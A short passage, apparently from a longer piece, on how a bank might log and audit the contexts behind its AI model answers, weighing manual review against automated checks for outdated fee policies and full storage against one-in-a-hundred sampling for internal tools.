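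A reviewer who spends five minutes on each logged record can check 84 in seven hours, or 0.17 percent of the bank's daily requests. Unread records have no effect on customers unless something else draws attention to them, and they can hurt the bank, since a customer's lawyer could show that it held proof of the wrong fee for months and never looked. These are mainly reasons to check the records automatically. A daily program could compare the version in each stored context with the version in force. It would have flagged the late-fee answers on 1 July if someone had entered the new policy's start date somewhere the program could read it.

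A bank could reasonably store full contexts for agents that take actions and for assistants that write to customers. For internal questions, it could keep only identifiers and hashes, plus the full context of one request in a hundred. That sample is large enough to estimate how often the internal tool makes mistakes, but it is little use for investigating a particular mistake, because the bank will have no stored context for 99 of every 100. If an employee reads a wrong fee in the internal tool and repeats it to a customer, a low-risk answer becomes a high-risk one, and the bank would have to rebuild the context from whatever passages it still holds.
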